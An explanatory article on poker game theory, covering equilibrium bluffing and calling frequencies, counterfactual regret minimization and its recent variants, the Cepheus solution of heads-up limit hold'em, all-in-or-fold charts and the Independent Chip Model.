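In Spears's version of von Neumann's game, neither player has to randomize. The caller calls with every hand above a cutoff and folds every hand below it. The bettor cannot see the caller's hand, so the random deal is enough to make the caller's action unpredictable. Among hands that beat the bettor's bluffs but lose to the value bets, the caller could swap some calling hands for folding ones without giving the bettor a way to profit, as long as the caller called with the same proportion of them. Calling with the stronger hands is still more sensible, because it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some who bet badly.

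Some hands are equivalent, so reaching the right overall frequency may require a player to play the same kind of hand in different ways at random. Ferguson and Ferguson give an example from stud poker, in which some of each player's cards are face up. The bettor shows a five, six, seven and eight, and has a straight only if the hidden card is a four or a nine. The caller shows a pair of kings and also has one hidden card. Against a pot-sized bet, a caller with a four or a nine should always call, because that card makes the straight less likely. With any other card, the caller should fold 43 times in 70, or about 61 percent of the time. When the bettor is bluffing, the caller holds one of these other cards 35 times in 43. The chance that a bluff succeeds is therefore 35/43 × 43/70, which is exactly half.

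Solver charts often mix actions for many hands in the same spot. Calling and folding may be worth the same with several hands, and the calls can be divided among those hands in different ways without changing the total. The exact percentage in one cell may then matter little, even though the total matters a great deal. *Why I'm More Exploitable Than You*, also from Galfond's site, describes solver output where one hand bets 35 percent of the time and another raises 12 percent and calls 88. It advises against memorizing such numbers, since nobody can reproduce them at the table for every hand and every set of shared cards.

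### What a wrong frequency costs

Take a first player in Kuhn poker who bets every king and calls with two thirds of queens, as in the equilibrium with a = 1/3, but bluffs at some other rate. The average results, in chips per hand, are:

| How often the first player bluffs with a jack | Against the equilibrium strategy | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1/18 | −2/18 |
| 1/3 of the time | −1/18 | −1/18 |
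| Always | −1/18 | −5/18 |

The middle column never changes because the equilibrium opponent calls with a third of queens however often the player bluffs, and at that rate a player holding a jack loses the same on average by bluffing as by checking. An opponent who adapts will fold every queen to a player who never bluffs and call with every queen against one who always does, and here bluffing too much loses more than bluffing too little.

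Betting a queen, by contrast, is a pure mistake and costs the first player a sixth of a chip on average, even against the fixed equilibrium strategy.

Card Player describes equilibrium as a tipping point. If a player who should call half the time calls only 48 percent of the time, the opponent's best reply is to bluff with every available hand, although the profit is small. When the pot and the bet are each 100 chips, a bluff wins 100 chips 52 percent of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, for an average profit of 4 chips.

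Training against a solver can hide these errors. Galfond (2026), in *A Pile of Non-Mistakes*, describes players who see that a frightening river bluff has an EV of about zero and decide to skip it. They do the same in many similar spots, and none of these decisions loses EV by the solver's measure. Together, however, they leave the range with too few bluffs, and a reasonably sharp human opponent will start to notice that these players hardly ever bluff.

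### Before the final round

The final-round formulas assume that a call leads straight to a showdown. On the flop or turn, the caller may have to pay again, so the bettor can bluff with many more hands.

Ferguson and Ferguson study a game with several rounds in which new cards never change who is ahead. In one example the pot is $20, three rounds remain and the smaller stack is $260, just enough for three pot-sized bets. The bettor has the winning hand a quarter of the time, or 8 times in 32. If the opponent keeps calling, the equilibrium looks like this:

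| Round | Pot before the bet | Bet | Winning hands that bet | Bluffs | Share of bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | $20 | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Second | $60 | $60 | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| Third | $180 | $180 | 8 | 4 | 33% |

Only the last line matches the one-third rule. On the first round, more than two-thirds of the bets are bluffs, yet the caller cannot profit by calling more often. After a call, the bettor gives up with 9 of the 27 hands, and the caller wins $40 from each. The bettor bets again with the other 18, and the caller can do no better than fold, losing the $20 from the first call. The wins and losses both total $360, so calling the first bet breaks even. A player who used the one-third rule on the first round would bluff with 4 hands instead of 19.

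In this model the caller still calls each bet half the time, but that rate also changes once weak hands can improve. In *Poker Toy Game II*, a blog post about solver output, one player bluffs on the flop with ace-two, which has about 16.4 percent equity against the other player's pair of kings. A pot-sized bluff has an EV of zero if the player with kings folds 34 percent of the time. That is lower than the 50 percent given by the final-round formula, because the bluff sometimes wins even when called.

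That figure is also wrong, because ace-two can win without bluffing. In the solver's solution, betting ace-two is worth the same as checking it, and checking is worth more than zero. If there were no further betting, a check would win 16.4 percent of the pot on average, and the kings would have to fold about 45 percent of the time to make a bluff worth the same. But the value of a check also depends on how both players bet all their other hands on the turn and river, so no formula based only on the pot and the bet can give the right frequency.

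## How a solver finds an equilibrium: counterfactual regret minimization

Setting two values equal works only if the hands that mix actions are already known. They are easy to work out in Kuhn poker, but in a game with millions of decisions, the solver has to compute both which hands mix and how often.

### Linear programming and its memory problem

One way to solve a game is to write it out as a table. The table for Kuhn poker has a row for each of the first player's 27 complete plans and a column for each of the second player's 64. Each cell holds the first player's average result when those two plans are played against each other. The first player chooses a probability for each row so that the average result is at least v against every column, with v as large as possible. The average against each column is a sum of the probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so linear programming, a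 standard technique for such problems, can find the answer. It gives v = −1/18, as the hand calculation did.

But a complete plan names an action at every information set, so each new decision multiplies the number of plans. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets, yet Bowling and colleagues put its number of complete plans above 10^86.

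In the 1990s Koller and colleagues, following earlier work by Romanovskii, avoided this explosion by describing a strategy with one number for each sequence of a player's own actions. The number is the probability that the player takes all of those actions when the chance arises. In Kuhn poker, a first player holding a queen has four such numbers, one each for betting, checking, checking then calling, and checking then folding. The first two add up to 1, and the last two add up to the number for checking. The problem is still linear, but its size grows with the game tree instead of with the number of plans.

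According to *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, the first competition programs solved simplified poker games with off-the-shelf linear programming packages. In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm used this method on Rhode Island hold'em, an invented game with 3.94 million information sets. Memory then became the obstacle, because even efficient linear programming methods need an amount that grows with the square of the number of information sets. A game a thousand times larger needs a million times the memory, and heads-up limit hold'em is about 3.5 million times larger than Rhode Island hold'em.

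### Regret and regret matching

Most poker solvers instead start with poor strategies for both players and improve them through repeated self-play. They usually use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which only needs memory proportional to the number of information sets.

Suppose a player has faced the same decision many times. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned in total by choosing it every time, with the opponent's play unchanged. Regret is negative if the action would have earned less than the player's actual choices.

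Regret matching sets the player's next strategy by making each action's probability proportional to its accumulated regret, with negative regrets counted as zero. If the regrets are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −25 for folding, the player raises 75 percent of the time and calls 25 percent. If no action has positive regret, the player takes each action with equal probability.

With this rule, average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues prove this for a variant of the rule in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, and the same argument works for the original. Let Δ be the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, and |A| the number of actions. Each new regret is an action's payoff minus the player's average payoff, so the new regrets sum to zero when weighted by the probabilities the player used. Those probabilities are proportional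 to the old positive regrets, so the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most |A|Δ² with each decision. After T decisions no regret can exceed Δ√(|A|T), so the average regret is at most Δ√|A|/√T.

### Counterfactual values

A poker strategy covers many linked decisions, and treating each complete plan as one action would bring back the 10^86 plans. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a solver can run regret matching separately at each information set. To do this, it has to measure regret in what they called counterfactual values. For player i, the counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

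v(I, a) = sum over positions h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a)

Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to position h, and u(h, a) is the player's average payoff after taking action a there if both players then follow their current strategies. The formula leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier actions, as though the player had been trying to reach I. It therefore gives useful regrets even for decisions that the player's current strategy never reaches, and it weights the opponent's possible hands correctly.

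Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, set out each iteration in four steps:

1. Work down the tree from the deal, calculating the probability of reaching each position under the current strategies.
2. Work back up from the final payoffs, calculating the counterfactual value of every action at every information set.
3. Add to each action's accumulated regret the difference between its value and the value of the current mixed strategy.
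4. Use regret matching to set the next strategy, and add the current strategy to a running average.

The solver stores two numbers for each action, its accumulated regret and its contribution to the average strategy.

### Three updates with a jack

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker is making the opening decision with a jack, and both players start by choosing each action half the time. The opponent has a queen or a king, and each of these deals has a probability of 1/6.

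A bet loses half a chip on average, because at this stage the opponent folds half the time even with a king. A check loses 1.25 chips on average. Half the time the opponent checks too, and the first player loses one chip. Otherwise the opponent bets, and the first player is equally likely to fold and lose one chip or call and lose two. The current strategy bets and checks equally often, so it loses 0.875 chips on average. Betting does 0.375 chips better and checking 0.375 worse. Multiplying these differences by 1/3, the total probability of the two deals, gives regrets of +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking. Only betting has positive regret, so on the second iteration the first player bluffs with every jack.

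The second player has also changed strategy, and now calls every bet with a queen or a king and bets every hand after a check. A bluff therefore loses two chips, while checking and then folding loses one. Checking would have been one chip better than what the first player did, so the regret for checking rises by 1/3 to 5/24. The regret for betting stays at 1/8, or 3/24. In the next strategy, the first player bluffs with a jack three times in eight.

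| Iteration | Bluffing rate | Result of betting | Result of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking | Next bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 1/8 | 5/24 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −1/12 | 1/3 | 0% |

### Why the average converges

At equilibrium, the first player bluffs with anywhere from zero to a third of the jacks. In the table, the bluffing frequency jumps from 50 percent to 100, then drops to 37.5 and then to zero. When the second player responds by folding queens, bluffing will become profitable again. Li and Huang (2026) note in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that the strategies can keep cycling while their averages converge.

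The averages converge because of what regret measures. Let R₁ and R₂ be the players' average regrets, and let σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ be their average strategies. R₁ compares player 1's results with those of the best fixed strategy against everything player 2 has done so far. Facing all of player 2's past strategies in turn earns the same on average as facing σ̄₂ throughout, so R₁ is also a comparison with the best response to σ̄₂. The same holds for R₂ with the players exchanged. In a zero-sum game the players' actual results cancel when the two regrets are added, which leaves

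max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, σ̄₂) − min over σ₂ of u(σ̄₁, σ₂) = R₁ + R₂

The left side is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. If each regret is below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. The latest pair of strategies has no such guarantee, because each player's regret is calculated over all the strategies the opponent has used.

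For this argument to work, the average must weight each iteration by the probability that the player's own actions reach the decision. Suppose the first player always checks a queen on one iteration and then calls a bet 20 percent of the time. On another iteration, the player checks a queen 25 percent of the time and then calls 80 percent of the time. The average calling rate is (1 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 1.25 = 32 percent, rather than the 50 percent an unweighted average would give.

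### What the theorem guarantees

Zinkevich and colleagues' theorem links the separate decisions to the whole game. A player's average regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive average regrets at that player's information sets. Regret matching keeps each of those small, so after T iterations

average regret ≤ Δ × (number of the player's information sets) × √|A| / √T

where |A| is now the largest number of actions at any decision. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium. With more players, low regret no longer implies that.

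The guarantee is weak for practical purposes. In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to 2 and each player has six information sets with two actions, so the bound is about 34/√T chips. Guaranteeing an average regret below a hundredth of a chip would take about 11.5 million iterations, and halving that limit would take four times as many. The formula also implies that the iterations needed should grow with the square of the number of information sets, but when Zinkevich and colleagues solved simplified hold'em games of different sizes, the iterations needed grew only in proportion to the number of information sets.

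### Monte Carlo CFR

A full iteration visits every position in the game, which is slow when the game is large. Monte Carlo CFR visits only a random sample of positions and uses it to estimate the regrets. The estimates are noisy, but each iteration takes far less time, so the strategies start improving much sooner.

Zinkevich and colleagues already used a form of this in 2007, sampling the deal. Their largest simplified version of heads-up limit hold'em had 1.65 trillion positions, but with both players' cards fixed, each iteration visited only 18,496 of them. A single processor core completed about 750 iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days on four processors, the average strategy was exploitable by less than 13 mbb per hand within the simplified game. The solver had by then visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average. Two billion iterations,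 which took less than 14 days, reduced the exploitability to 2.2 mbb per hand. The games they solved were about a hundred times larger than those earlier methods had solved.

### CFR+

The programmer Oskari Tammelin devised CFR+, which made it possible to solve all of heads-up limit hold'em. It goes back to visiting the whole game on every iteration and makes three further changes to the original method.

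The most important change is to reset negative regrets to zero after every iteration. In the jack example, checking had a regret of −1/8 after the first iteration. If the solver had reset it to zero, the second iteration would have raised it to 1/3 instead of 5/24, and the next bluffing rate would have been 27 percent instead of 37.5 percent.

The second player's decision with a queen shows why this helps. After two iterations, folding to a bet has a regret of −5/12, because the first player has been betting too many weak hands. Suppose the first player now bets every king and nothing else. Folding gains 1/6 in regret on each iteration, so under ordinary regret matching the second player starts folding queens only after three iterations. With the reset, the second player folds two thirds of them after one iteration. Tammelin and colleagues prove more generally that the new rule keeps regret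 low even compared with a player who may switch actions a limited number of times, while ordinary regret matching can do very badly by that standard.

CFR+ also updates the players in turn, so the second player responds to the strategy the first has just produced. Li and Huang report that this routinely makes the method 10 to 100 times faster, and that nobody has fully explained why. Their tests on a family of small games showed that seeing the opponent's new strategy, a common explanation, does not by itself account for the speed. When they gave the second player that strategy only as a temporary forecast, which did not enter the accumulated regrets, the remaining error was 5 to 154 times larger than with ordinary alternation.

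The last change gives later iterations more weight in the average because early strategies are poor. Iteration 100, for example, counts a hundred times as much as iteration 1. In tests by Tammelin and colleagues, however, the same weighting made the original CFR perform worse.

The convergence proof for CFR+ guarantees no faster rate than CFR's, but CFR+ needed far fewer iterations in experiments. On randomly generated games with 1,000 strategies for each player, CFR took 510 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, while CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, a level CFR had not reached after 10,000.

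### Discounted CFR

CFR+ still gives early regrets their full weight, which can slow it badly when some actions are terrible. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) give the example of a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first iteration the solver tries all three equally often and loses about 333,333 on average. The two reasonable actions then have regrets of about 333,333 and 333,334, so the solver chooses between them almost equally. Each later iteration changes these totals by at most one, and CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the best action. Poker has a milder version of this problem because a player can put in a whole stack with a hopeless hand.

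Their simplest remedy, linear CFR, multiplies each iteration's regrets by the iteration number. It solves the example in 970 iterations. After 1,000 iterations, the first has about 1/500,000 of the total weight, compared with 1/1,000 under equal weighting.

Discounted CFR treats positive and negative regrets differently. At iteration t it multiplies accumulated positive regrets by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1), which is a half at the first iteration but 0.97 by the tenth. It halves accumulated negative regrets at every iteration. An action that has done badly can therefore recover quickly, while one that has done well keeps most of its positive regret. The average strategy weights iteration t by t². With these settings, Discounted CFR beat CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested.

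In very large games, some solvers save time by skipping actions with very negative regret. Repeated halving interferes with this by keeping regrets from becoming that negative. Linear CFR does not have this problem and also works with sampling.

### Gains in 2025 and 2026

Several recent improvements discount early iterations even more heavily. Discounted CFR multiplies the accumulated average strategy by (t/(t + 1))^γ at each iteration t. With the usual γ of 2, this factor reaches 0.9 by iteration 19, so rough early strategies keep a good deal of influence. In *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2026), Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm instead start γ at 15 or 30 and lower it gradually. In a 1,000-iteration run starting at 30, the factor takes 272 iterations to reach 0.9. The change takes fewer than 15 lines of code. They chose the schedules on three small games and tested them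 on 17, including large poker games. In many of the 17, the remaining error was several orders of magnitude smaller for the same running time.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI system called AlphaEvolve rewrite the update rules. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to modify a program's code, scores the result and builds on the better versions. Starting from CFR+, it produced VAD-CFR, which had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations. The comparison included one of the methods with a γ schedule. A much simpler version, WOP-CFR, came first in 14 games.

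The most valuable part of VAD-CFR was leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average. Without this delay, exploitability was typically about a hundred times higher on games outside the training set. The delay is half the length of the runs on which AlphaEvolve scored its candidates, so runs of a different length might need a different delay. Li and colleagues have no proof that their methods converge, and they tested only games with fewer than 350,000 information states.

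*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) presents a version of predictive CFR+ with a stronger guarantee. Predictive CFR+ forecasts the next regrets from recent ones. It can become unstable when its accumulated regrets shrink, because each new result then changes the strategy more. The new version keeps the overall size of the accumulated regrets from falling. Its error bound after T iterations is proportional to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so ten times as many iterations reduce the bound tenfold instead of about threefold.

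For games with several linked decisions, their proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's own actions can lead to all of that player's decisions. A poker game does not meet this requirement if, for example, no equilibrium includes raising with seven-two, because the player then never faces the decisions that follow that raise. In their experiments, no method was best on every game. With most of the methods, the latest strategy also converged rapidly without averaging, which the theory does not yet explain.

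Faster programs can help as much as better update rules. The *GPU-CFR* program arranges the whole calculation in advance so that a graphics processor can repeat it with very little overhead. Li and Huang measured it at 30 to 80 times the speed of the best earlier program for graphics processors. On their four largest games, it was 14 to 258 times faster than a leading program for ordinary processors. It took 0.4 milliseconds to run one iteration on a no-limit hold'em position from the turn onwards, with 83,040 information sets. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that its program reached about one-seventh the exploitability of the open-source program PokerRL in the same time on a small river position. Both programs can run existing update rules, so these gains should largely add to those from better discounting.

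### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

Fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises make limit hold'em much smaller than no-limit. The heads-up version still has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only in their suits. By 2012 the largest simplified versions researchers had solved with CFR were several hundred times smaller than that. In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved the full game, and they called the resulting program Cepheus.

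Storing the regrets and the average strategy in the ordinary way would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded the values to whole numbers and arranged similar hands next to each other, so they could use each value to help predict the next and store only the prediction errors. This reduced the total to 10.9 terabytes. They divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread them over 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration of CFR+ took about an hour, and the computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, using 900 years of processor time.

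Cepheus plays the strategy from the final iteration of CFR+. The team also computed an average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The theorem does not guarantee that the final strategy will be good, but the team could rely on it because they had computed a best response to it over the whole game and measured its exploitability at 0.986 mbb per hand.

They called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. Imagine someone who plays the best possible counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61.3 million hands. Results on a single hand have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold for statistical significance at the 95 percent level is

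1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or 1.05 mbb. Cepheus is just below it. Its ideal opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds over that lifetime on average, but luck would still leave him or her behind about 6 percent of the time.

The solution also shows how much the dealer's seat is worth. As dealer, Cepheus earns at least 87.7 mbb per hand against any opponent. In the other seat, it prevents any dealer from earning more than 89.7 mbb per hand. The value of the game to the dealer is therefore between these figures, or about 9 bb/100.

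Bowling and colleagues later matched Cepheus against older programs, playing each deal twice with the seats exchanged to reduce luck. All figures are in mbb per hand:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against human professionals in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris, yet it lost no more to Cepheus than Polaris did. A match against an equilibrium strategy can therefore fail to reveal even very large weaknesses.

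Players had long argued about whether to "limp", which means just calling the big blind as the first action. In the opening charts, Cepheus limps as dealer only 0.06 percent of the time, and no more than 0.5 percent of the time with any particular hand. It otherwise raises or folds, as conventional wisdom recommends. Some strong human players often made the last raise the rules allow before the flop, but Cepheus almost never does so as dealer, even with a pair of aces. As the big blind, it plays more hands against a raise than most people do and re-raises much more often with small pairs such as threes and fours. Another equilibrium could have different frequencies.

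## Computing a chart when the only choices are all-in or fold

Solving heads-up limit hold'em took 900 years of processor time, mostly because a call before the flop leads to three more rounds of betting. With short stacks, players often reduce the game to two decisions. The small blind either goes all-in (called shoving) or folds. If the small blind shoves, the big blind calls or folds. After a call, neither player has any decisions left, so the average result depends only on the two hands, and a laptop can compute both players' charts.

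### Equities and card removal

The calculation needs the equity of each of the 169 hand types against every other. The blog post *Exact poker win probabilities* describes how to compute the whole table without sampling. There are 14,196 pairings of two different types. After both players are dealt their cards, the remaining 48 can produce 1,712,304 sets of five shared cards. Suits also matter slightly. For example, a king does better against an ace of a different suit, because the ace then cannot make a higher flush in the king's suit. With up to seven suit patterns per match-up, the program had to go through 87.3 billion deals. This took about 45 minutes on a laptop at first, and 5 minutes after the programmer moved the work to the graphics chip and optimized it.

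The calculation also depends on how often each pair of hands meets, which blockers affect. Suppose the big blind calls only with TT+ and AQ+, a total of 62 combinations. A small blind with six-five blocks none of them, so 62 of the big blind's 1,225 possible hands call, or 5.1 percent. A small blind with ace-five leaves only three combinations of pocket aces, 12 of ace-king and 12 of ace-queen, which reduces the calling hands to 51, or 4.2 percent. A shove with ace-five therefore gets called about 18 percent less often, which is one reason weak aces rank high in these charts.

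Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The blinds are 1 and 2 chips, the stacks are astronomically large, and the small blind shoves only with a pair of aces, which comes once in 221 hands. The big blind can afford to call only with the other two aces, one hand in 1,225, and the players then split the pot on average. The small blind's result is

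(220/221) × (−1) + (1/221) × (1,224/1,225) × 2 = −1 + 3,673/270,725 ≈ −0.986 chips

This is barely better than always folding. Miltersen and Sørensen knew of no strategy with a better proven guarantee at that depth, although they were sure that one exists.

### When to shove and when to call

Let both players start the hand with S big blinds, and count results from before they post the blinds. A small blind who folds then loses 0.5, and a big blind who folds loses 1. (The earlier nine-six example counted posted chips as already gone, which made folding worth zero. The difference between the two actions is the same either way.)

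Let c be the probability that the big blind calls, and e the small blind's equity against the hands that call. If the big blind folds, the small blind wins 1. If the big blind calls, the pot is 2S, and the small blind collects 2Se of it on average after putting in S. Shoving is better than folding when

(1 − c) + c(2Se − S) > −0.5

The big blind's average result from calling is also 2Se − S, where e is now the big blind's own equity against the shoving range. Folding costs 1, so calling is better when

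2Se − S > −1, which gives e > (S − 1) / (2S)

At 10 big blinds the caller needs equity of 9/20, or 45 percent. The requirement rises from 40 percent at 5 big blinds to 47.5 percent at 20, because the blind already in the pot is a smaller share of a larger stack.

The small blind can shove with much weaker hands. Take a hand at 10 big blinds that has 35 percent equity when the big blind calls, which happens 37 percent of the time:

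0.63 + 0.37 × (2 × 10 × 0.35 − 10) = 0.63 − 1.11 = −0.48

The shove loses money on average, but it loses 0.02 big blinds less than folding, so it is correct. If the big blind called 38 percent of the time instead, the shove would lose 0.52 big blinds on average and the small blind should fold.

### From best responses to two charts

To find the small blind's best response to a fixed calling chart for the big blind, the program goes through the 169 hand types. For each one, it adds up the card-removal weights of the calling hands to get c, averages its equities against those hands with the same weights to get e, and checks the first condition. It finds the big blind's best response to a fixed shoving chart in the same way, using the second condition.

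Suppose the big blind starts by calling every shove with stacks of 10 big blinds. The small blind then needs 47.5 percent equity against a random hand to shove, and does so with a little over half of all hands. Against that range, the big blind's weakest hands have less than the 45 percent equity needed to call, so the big blind should fold them. Once the big blind folds some hands, the small blind can profitably shove weaker hands than before, and that wider range lets the big blind call more often.

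Alternating between the two players' best responses does not always reach an equilibrium. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare trace these responses across a grid of possible ranges for different values of M, the stack divided by the total of the blinds and antes. The responses meet at an equilibrium when M is 1 or 2, but the slides label the M = 3 case unstable. A player making a best response shoves a borderline hand either every time or never, so each player overreacts to the other.

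Averaging solves this problem. In the version that Ganzfried and Sandholm (2008), in *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments*, describe, each player responds to the opponent's average chart, and in round t updates their own average by the rule

new average = (1 − 1/t) × old average + (1/t) × best response

If shoving a hand was the best response in six of the first ten rounds, its cell shows 60 percent. Each further round changes the average less, so the overreactions shrink. This method is called fictitious play. In two-player zero-sum games, its averages converge to an equilibrium, as do those of counterfactual regret minimization. Neither method has to list all 2^169 possible charts in which each hand is either always shoved or always folded.

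Ganzfried and Sandholm published charts for stacks of 7.5 big blinds. The table gives the ranges for the small blind against the big blind when each player is trying only to win chips. It omits four hands that the small blind shoves less than a fifth of the time. Their game also had a third player who has already folded, which slightly changes the card-removal weights.

| | Small blind shoves | Big blind calls |
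|---|---|---|
| Share of hands | 63.3% | 46.6% |
| Pairs, aces and kings | All | All |
| Queen-high | All suited, Q4o+ | Q3s+, Q7o+ |
| Jack-high | All suited, J7o+ | J7s+, J8o+ |
| Ten-high | T4s+, T7o+ | T8s+, T9o |
| Nine-high | 95s+, 97o+ | 98s |
| Lower | 84s+, 74s+, 64s+, 53s+, 43s, 87o, 76o | None |

The small blind shoves with seven-six, but the big blind folds the same hand when facing a shove, because only the shover can win without a showdown.

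Both ranges are narrower at 10 big blinds, which corresponds to an M of about 6.7 without antes. The MIT slides suggest that the big blind should call with about two thirds as many hands as the small blind shoves at an M of 6, and half as many at 9. By this rule, a big blind who calls with 37 percent of hands at 10 big blinds faces a shoving range of about 56 percent. According to the slides, the small blind's biggest mistake would be to shove fewer than half of all hands, even at an M of 10. In introducing the SAGE System, a rule of thumb for these situations, Card Player likewise finds that most players play far too tightly.

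Published charts often cover every stack size in one grid. In Match Poker's version, each cell holds a number of big blinds instead of a colour. One grid gives the largest stack with which the small blind should shove each hand, and a second gives the largest with which the big blind should call. This assumes that a hand worth shoving with one stack is also worth shoving with any smaller one, which is not always true. Miltersen and Sørensen found that the small blind should shove jack-two offsuit and fold four-three suited with 3 big blinds, but do the opposite with 6. At 3 big blinds, the big blind calls with many poor hands with two middling cards, which are ahead of four-three but often behind a jack. At 6, the calling hands are stronger and more often include a jack with a higher second card.

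Very few hands in these charts need to be mixed, meaning shoved sometimes and folded otherwise. Miltersen and Sørensen proved that with equal stacks of about 6.7 big blinds, every optimal shoving chart must mix eight-six offsuit, and no other hand needs mixing. They found no stack size at which the small blind had to mix more than one hand.

### What the restriction costs

A real player may also call the blind, raise a smaller amount or see a flop, so a player who follows an all-in-or-fold chart could in principle give up a lot. Miltersen and Sørensen measured this loss for the heads-up finish of real small-stakes tournaments on PartyPoker.com. The blinds were 300 and 600 and there were 8,000 chips in play, so the shorter stack never exceeded 6.7 big blinds.

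Miltersen and Sørensen restricted one player to going all-in or folding but left the opponent free to do anything. When the small blind is restricted, the opponent can only call or fold in response to an all-in bet. Restricting the big blind is harder to analyze because the small blind acts first and can open with any bet. Miltersen and Sørensen gave the big blind a strategy that ignores the size of that bet when choosing whether to go all-in or fold. The small blind's best choice is then to put in as little as possible, so they only had to solve the case in which the small blind just calls.

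The outcome of each hand determines the stacks for the next, so the calculation treated the tournament as 318 linked situations, one for each seat and each division of the chips in steps of 50. It started with 0 and 1 as the lower and upper bounds on a player's chance of winning the tournament. Solving every situation with these bounds as payoffs gave tighter bounds, which were used as payoffs in the next round, and this continued until the lower and upper bounds met. The whole process took about 20,000 linear programs and roughly two weeks of processor time.

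From any position, the winning chances that the restricted strategy guarantees to the two seats add up to more than 98.6 percent. The true chances add up to 100, so a player restricted to all-in or fold gives up less than 1.4 percentage points compared with perfect play. Even shoving every hand gives up at most 5.3 points. The loss from a sensible short-stack strategy should be a little smaller than 1.4 points, because the computed strategy sometimes folds in the big blind when checking would be free. The bound holds only for stacks this short, so it doesn't limit how much a player with 15 big blinds loses by never making a small raise.

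The calculation also confirmed that a player's chance of winning a heads-up tournament is very close to their share of the chips. Using charts that maximize chips in each separate hand reduced a player's chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points. Heads-up players can therefore treat chips as money, but not when three or more players are competing for several prizes.

### Converting chips into prize money

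When three players remained in the 2019 World Series of Poker Main Event, they held 67.6, 120.4 and 326.8 million chips and were playing for $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. Diaconis and Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, point out that dividing the $20 million in proportion to chips makes no sense, because the leader would get $12.7 million, more than first prize, and the player with the fewest chips would get $2.6 million, less than third prize.

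The usual solution is the Independent Chip Model (ICM), which goes back to a 1986 newspaper article by the poker writer Mason Malmuth. A player's chance of finishing first is their share of all the chips. To find the chance of finishing second, the model supposes that a particular opponent has won, removes that opponent's chips and takes the player's share of the rest. If player i has sᵢ of the S chips in play (S now means the total, not a stack in big blinds), then

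P(i finishes first) = sᵢ / S

P(i finishes second) = sum over opponents j of (sⱼ / S) × sᵢ / (S − sⱼ)

The chances of finishing in lower places are calculated in the same way. A stack's value is the sum of each prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. For the three finalists, the model gives values of $5.325 million, $6.287 million and $8.388 million.

A solver can then run the same calculation with prize money in place of chips. According to *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (Inariba, 2026), tournament solvers use ICM values as the payoffs at the end of a hand, either directly or as a starting point for further refinement.

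### Why calling ranges tighten

Suppose three players have 4,500 chips each, the blinds are 300 and 600, and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20. The button folds and the small blind shoves. The ICM values the big blind's possible outcomes as follows:

| Big blind's decision | Stack afterwards | First | Second | Third | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folds | 3,900 | 28.9% | 32.0% | 39.1% | $31.87 |
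| Calls and wins | 9,000 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | $43.33 |
| Calls and loses | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | $20.00 |

Compared with folding, a winning call gains 5,100 chips and a losing one loses 3,900, so a player who cared only about chips would need 43.3 percent equity to call. In prize money, a winning call gains $11.47 and a losing one loses $11.87, so the big blind needs 50.9 percent equity and must be the favourite against the shoving range.

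Ganzfried and Sandholm's charts for this situation show how large the effect is. They started from ICM values and then refined them by solving the rest of the tournament:

| | Playing for chips | Playing for prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Small blind shoves | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Big blind calls | 46.6% | 27.3% |

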